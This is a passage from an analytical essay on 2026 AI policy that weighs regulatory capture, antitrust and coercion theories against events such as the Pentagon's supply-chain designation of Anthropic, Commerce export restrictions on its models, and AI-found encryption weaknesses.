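Sacks has a point about the first two duties. A company that already employs evaluators and writes reports loses little when the law makes its competitors do the same, and Meta and xAI would probably have to change more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, who argued more generally that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

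The wait and the blocking power are harder to explain as capture. Both would bind Anthropic, and the wait would be four to six times as long as the one it has chosen for itself. The law would cover only frontier companies, so it would not burden small developers. One would expect these features if Anthropic wanted everyone to share a restraint that it found burdensome to adopt alone.

A leading company could still gain from the wait. If every frontier company had to pause for the same time after each major advance, the gaps between them would stay roughly the same, so Anthropic could slow down without losing its place. But the common-rules prediction already assumes this selfish motive, which doesn't require keeping anyone out of the market. The case for regulatory capture would be much stronger if the final law extended licences or fixed fees to small developers, or if Anthropic lobbied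 to remove the blocking power and keep only the reports.

In his objection, Sacks also overlooks the other form of capture, in which companies get a weak rule. By that standard, the shorter access period he reportedly secured in June was a small success for the companies the order covered.

The support of rival chief executives is weaker evidence than Anthropic's detailed proposal. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slowdown in September, two months before Amodei set out the proposed law, so they did not endorse its terms. OpenAI's position is especially unclear because its president helped finance a network that favors light regulation. The Brockmans made their disclosed donations in September 2025, a year before Altman backed the slowdown, so OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds or disagree with one another.

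If a member of Congress introduces Amodei's proposal as a bill, the companies' lobbying on the 60-day wait will be a better test than the September speeches.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that develops Musk's AI models. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

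The suit rests on a standard economic theory that companies can charge more if they agree to produce less, which harms customers. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly could harm subscribers in much the same way, whatever its purpose. In Gan's model of the race, the common pace is the one that serves the companies best as a group, which is also what a cartel aims for. But slowing down in this model greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so the public may gain from a restriction that would normally harm it.

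The suit's allegations don't show that the companies agreed on anything. Several chief executives could make similar statements because they face the same danger, or because each hopes the others will slow down. Asking Congress for a law also differs from making a private agreement, because Congress can reject the request or change the terms.

The threat of such suits helps explain why companies ask the government to act. Amodei had requested a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Gold reported that by October AI companies were raising antitrust in their lobbying. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information companies may share without letting them agree on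 how fast to build. A limit on speed would be legally safest if it came from a statute, and the racing models leave out this reason for the common-rules prediction.

### Influence that leaves no payment

Campaign filings would not include the calls to Trump in May or the state dinner where Mark Zuckerberg proposed the White House accord he then drafted. Meta spent the most of any technology company on the lobbying lists, but readers cannot tell from its total whether money, personal access or a shared dislike of regulation mattered most. Officials may also support a company's view because they depend on its technical knowledge or already agreed with it.

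Even recorded payments are often hard to classify. According to Curi, Musk gave more than $400 million in the midterms, about five times what all the AI super PACs spent. He controls a frontier AI company but also has interests in rockets, cars and immigration policy, so some but not all of that sum should count as AI money. Nonprofits can conceal their donors. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, Bot Mutiny reports, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Federal totals leave out spending on state politics, although state laws are the main ones that frontier companies in America have to obey. Meta, for example, has funded super PACs in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

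It is harder to know what would have happened without the money. Bores might have lost to Lasher anyway, and donors may give to legislators who already agree with them. High spending can even be a sign of weakness, since a company that doesn't fear regulation has little reason to lobby against it.

The new Congress will allow a better comparison. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of it, and both networks had supported candidates from each party. If Congress votes on overriding state AI laws, researchers can compare members whom Leading the Future supported with members of the same party, from similar districts, who received nothing. A difference would not prove that the money changed anyone's vote, because the network chose whom to support. The evidence would be stronger if members had stated their position before the donations arrived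 and then abandoned it.

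## Case reports of disputes between governments and companies

The coercion prediction holds that officials use their powers over AI companies for ends other than safety. Spending records and published orders provide little evidence on this, because officials often apply pressure in meetings, private letters and telephone calls. The public learns about it when a company sues, somebody leaks a letter or the two sides decide to speak, all of which happened in 2026.

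One well-documented case can show that a mechanism operated, such as an official threatening a company to get something and then carrying out the threat, but not how often this happens. If officials dealt with frontier AI companies 200 times a year and abused their powers in only 1% of those dealings, the chance of at least one abuse in a year would still be 87%. Known cases are also a skewed sample, because journalists report the dramatic ones and a company that quietly gives in leaves no court papers.

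### Two limits on military use

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the largely undisputed history. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

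That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. When the two men met on 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

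Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The agency that supervises housing finance also dropped Claude. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

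Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified it. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had demanded a role in approving operations, and had grown hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic answered that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that it had not objected to the operation. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "we are very close here".

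### How the courts ruled

The department had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on military systems | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
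| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Both rulings can be right about the statutes, because the 2018 law defines a risk more broadly than the older law does. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law. But the courts disagree about why the department acted, and this disagreement matters more for the coercion prediction.

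The evidence on motive better supports the California court. The two restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody in the record called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. The appeals court's strongest point is that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. This is a reasonable worry for a military that depends on a supplier, but it applies equally to every other AI company.

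On either court's account, officials in a dispute over contract terms used a power meant for threats to military systems. The department could have changed suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Stopping defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work did nothing to keep it out of weapons systems. That restriction went beyond the military's own needs, and it is the best evidence of coercion in the case.

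The power had also very rarely been used. Lawfare found only one earlier public use of either law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and no known designation of an American company. Suppose an open quarrel like this one had a 20% chance of leading to a designation if officials readily use their powers for ends other than safety, and a 4% chance if they do not. The likelihood ratio would then be 5, and someone who had given the coercion prediction a 50% chance should raise that to 83%. The main alternative to both explanations is that this administration is unusually willing to punish its critics. In that case, the episode is weaker evidence about governments in general than the ratio suggests.

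Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. If she is right, the case will lead other companies to agree to such demands without going to court.

The designation under the 2018 law was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory may come too late to keep Claude in military use,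 since a government lawyer said the Pentagon meant to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*).

### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude, so they protected the public only as far as the department kept its word. They offered even less protection once the department could turn to another company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, who was hardly neutral about a rival's contract, told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The theory of market failure predicts that unilateral restraint will be weak in this way, because a buyer who dislikes one company's limits can go to a company without them.

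The theory did not predict the refusal itself. No law required Anthropic to protect people who might be watched or killed by mistake, and the company put the $200 million agreement at risk to do so. It told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. Anthropic may have hoped to gain recruits and a good reputation, but it is unlikely to have expected these to be worth billions.

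The refusal therefore counts against both the underprovision and erosion predictions, and more strongly than the training delay of November 2026, which investors responded to by buying Anthropic's shares. But in the same month as the refusal, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. It may have kept one limit and dropped the other because losing military customers would hurt the company without stopping it from building better models, while a pause would have let its rivals overtake it. If so, competition erodes some limits much faster than others.

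### The licence demand of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary Order 14409, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence from his department. In it, he threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to Newstimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg obtained the letter.

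The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply and ended up cutting off every user. Two weeks later, the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

| Model | What the government did | Authority | Position on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
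| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Required a licence from 12 June; exempted a list of approved organisations on 26 June | Export control law | Restrictions lifted |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Required a licence from 12 June | Export control law | Restrictions lifted |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Pressed OpenAI to restrict the release | No published order | Limited release to partners the administration approved |

Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence, and has often done so to stop sales of chips to China. Just Security identified this power as the likely basis for the order, which the government never published. Applying it to people who only use a model was new. Customers of Fable 5 receive its answers, but the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that Commerce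 had said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

Members of Congress questioned the new use of the law in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Because the restrictions lasted only 18 days, a court may never decide whether they were legal.

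PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, names two critics, neither of them an AI executive, although accounts of the episode sometimes attribute its harshest criticism to AI executives. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected to an "ad hoc process" for releasing models. Saif Khan, a former adviser to President Biden, said the administration was doing far more damage to AI than anything Biden had tried. Khan had an obvious reason to prefer Biden's approach, and his description of an almost complete moratorium on new releases is accurate for only a few weeks. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it restricted them too.

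### Security as an aim, leverage as a result

Security was probably the administration's main aim in June, though the evidence is mixed. Restricting foreigners does little to stop an American criminal from misusing Fable 5, but the law Lutnick used was written to keep technology from foreign adversaries and may have been the quickest one available. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time. But it also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute, and it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after a review of security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials who mainly wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to do either. The episode therefore supports the coercion prediction much less than the Pentagon dispute does.

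The halt in sales gave officials leverage over Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that records the company's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Order 14409 had left such cooperation voluntary, but after two weeks without its best models on sale, Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse.

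Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had described the evidence only verbally and that it did not justify recalling models already in commercial use. If the safeguards were weak, Anthropic had released the models too early, as the theory of market failure would predict, and the state was right to step in. The state needlessly disrupted thousands of legitimate uses if the safeguards were sound. In either case, the shutdown took the models away from people using them to defend computer systems, including in allied countries.

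The haste is the clearest sign of government failure. Khan argued that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts or done the preparation that vetting models requires. The Commerce Department's testing centre had a small budget and repeatedly lost its directors, which supports his argument. The coercion prediction does not cover this kind of failure, which results from ignorance. The episode also counts against the capture prediction, because the government imposed costly restrictions on two of the country's leading AI companies, though at least one of them objected.

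### Weaknesses in encryption

In the autumn of 2026, companies and the US government dealt much more calmly with a more dangerous discovery. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, both companies promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They described the weaknesses as mathematical, long-standing and no immediate threat to the public.

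The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices the government issued on 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true if an attack is difficult now but likely to become practical. Officials did not explain this, and the conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026).

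According to the news site Digg, The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement does not mention this request and announces no pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

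### Restraint by companies and the state

The NSA could have requested a pause for safety or for secrecy. The agency protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, and secret weaknesses in encryption help it do so. But on 2 December it publicly urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move quickly to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses. If it had mainly wanted to exploit them, it would have preferred to say nothing.

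The government also seems to have asked the companies to cooperate when it could have tried to compel them. Six months earlier, Lutnick had taken two models off the market with one letter. No report suggests that officials threatened anything similar in December, when the companies kept their research going. This counts against the coercion prediction, although the December disagreement was between partners and much less bitter than the Pentagon dispute.

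The theory of market failure did not obviously predict the companies' conduct either. A broken encryption system would harm banks, hospitals and their customers, most of whom have no connection with Anthropic or OpenAI. Publishing the methods would have brought either company great scientific prestige. Both gave up that prestige, at least for now, without any assurance that the other would have kept quiet about the same discovery.

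Self-interest explains part of this. AI companies need encryption to protect their models and customers, and they plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. A company that published a working attack could also expect lawsuits. After June, both companies had good reason to fear what the government might do if they kept such a discovery to themselves, so the threat of state power may have encouraged their restraint. Even so, the case partly contradicts both theories, because private interest and public safety largely coincided and both sides acted on that.

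The evidence comes almost entirely from the companies and officials involved, who chose together what to reveal. They have not named the affected algorithms, so an ordinary business cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say.

The protection is also temporary. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third party could soon do the same. If that party is a foreign company or a criminal group, the restraint of Anthropic and OpenAI will have given organisations time to replace the old encryption, and its value will depend on how many did so.
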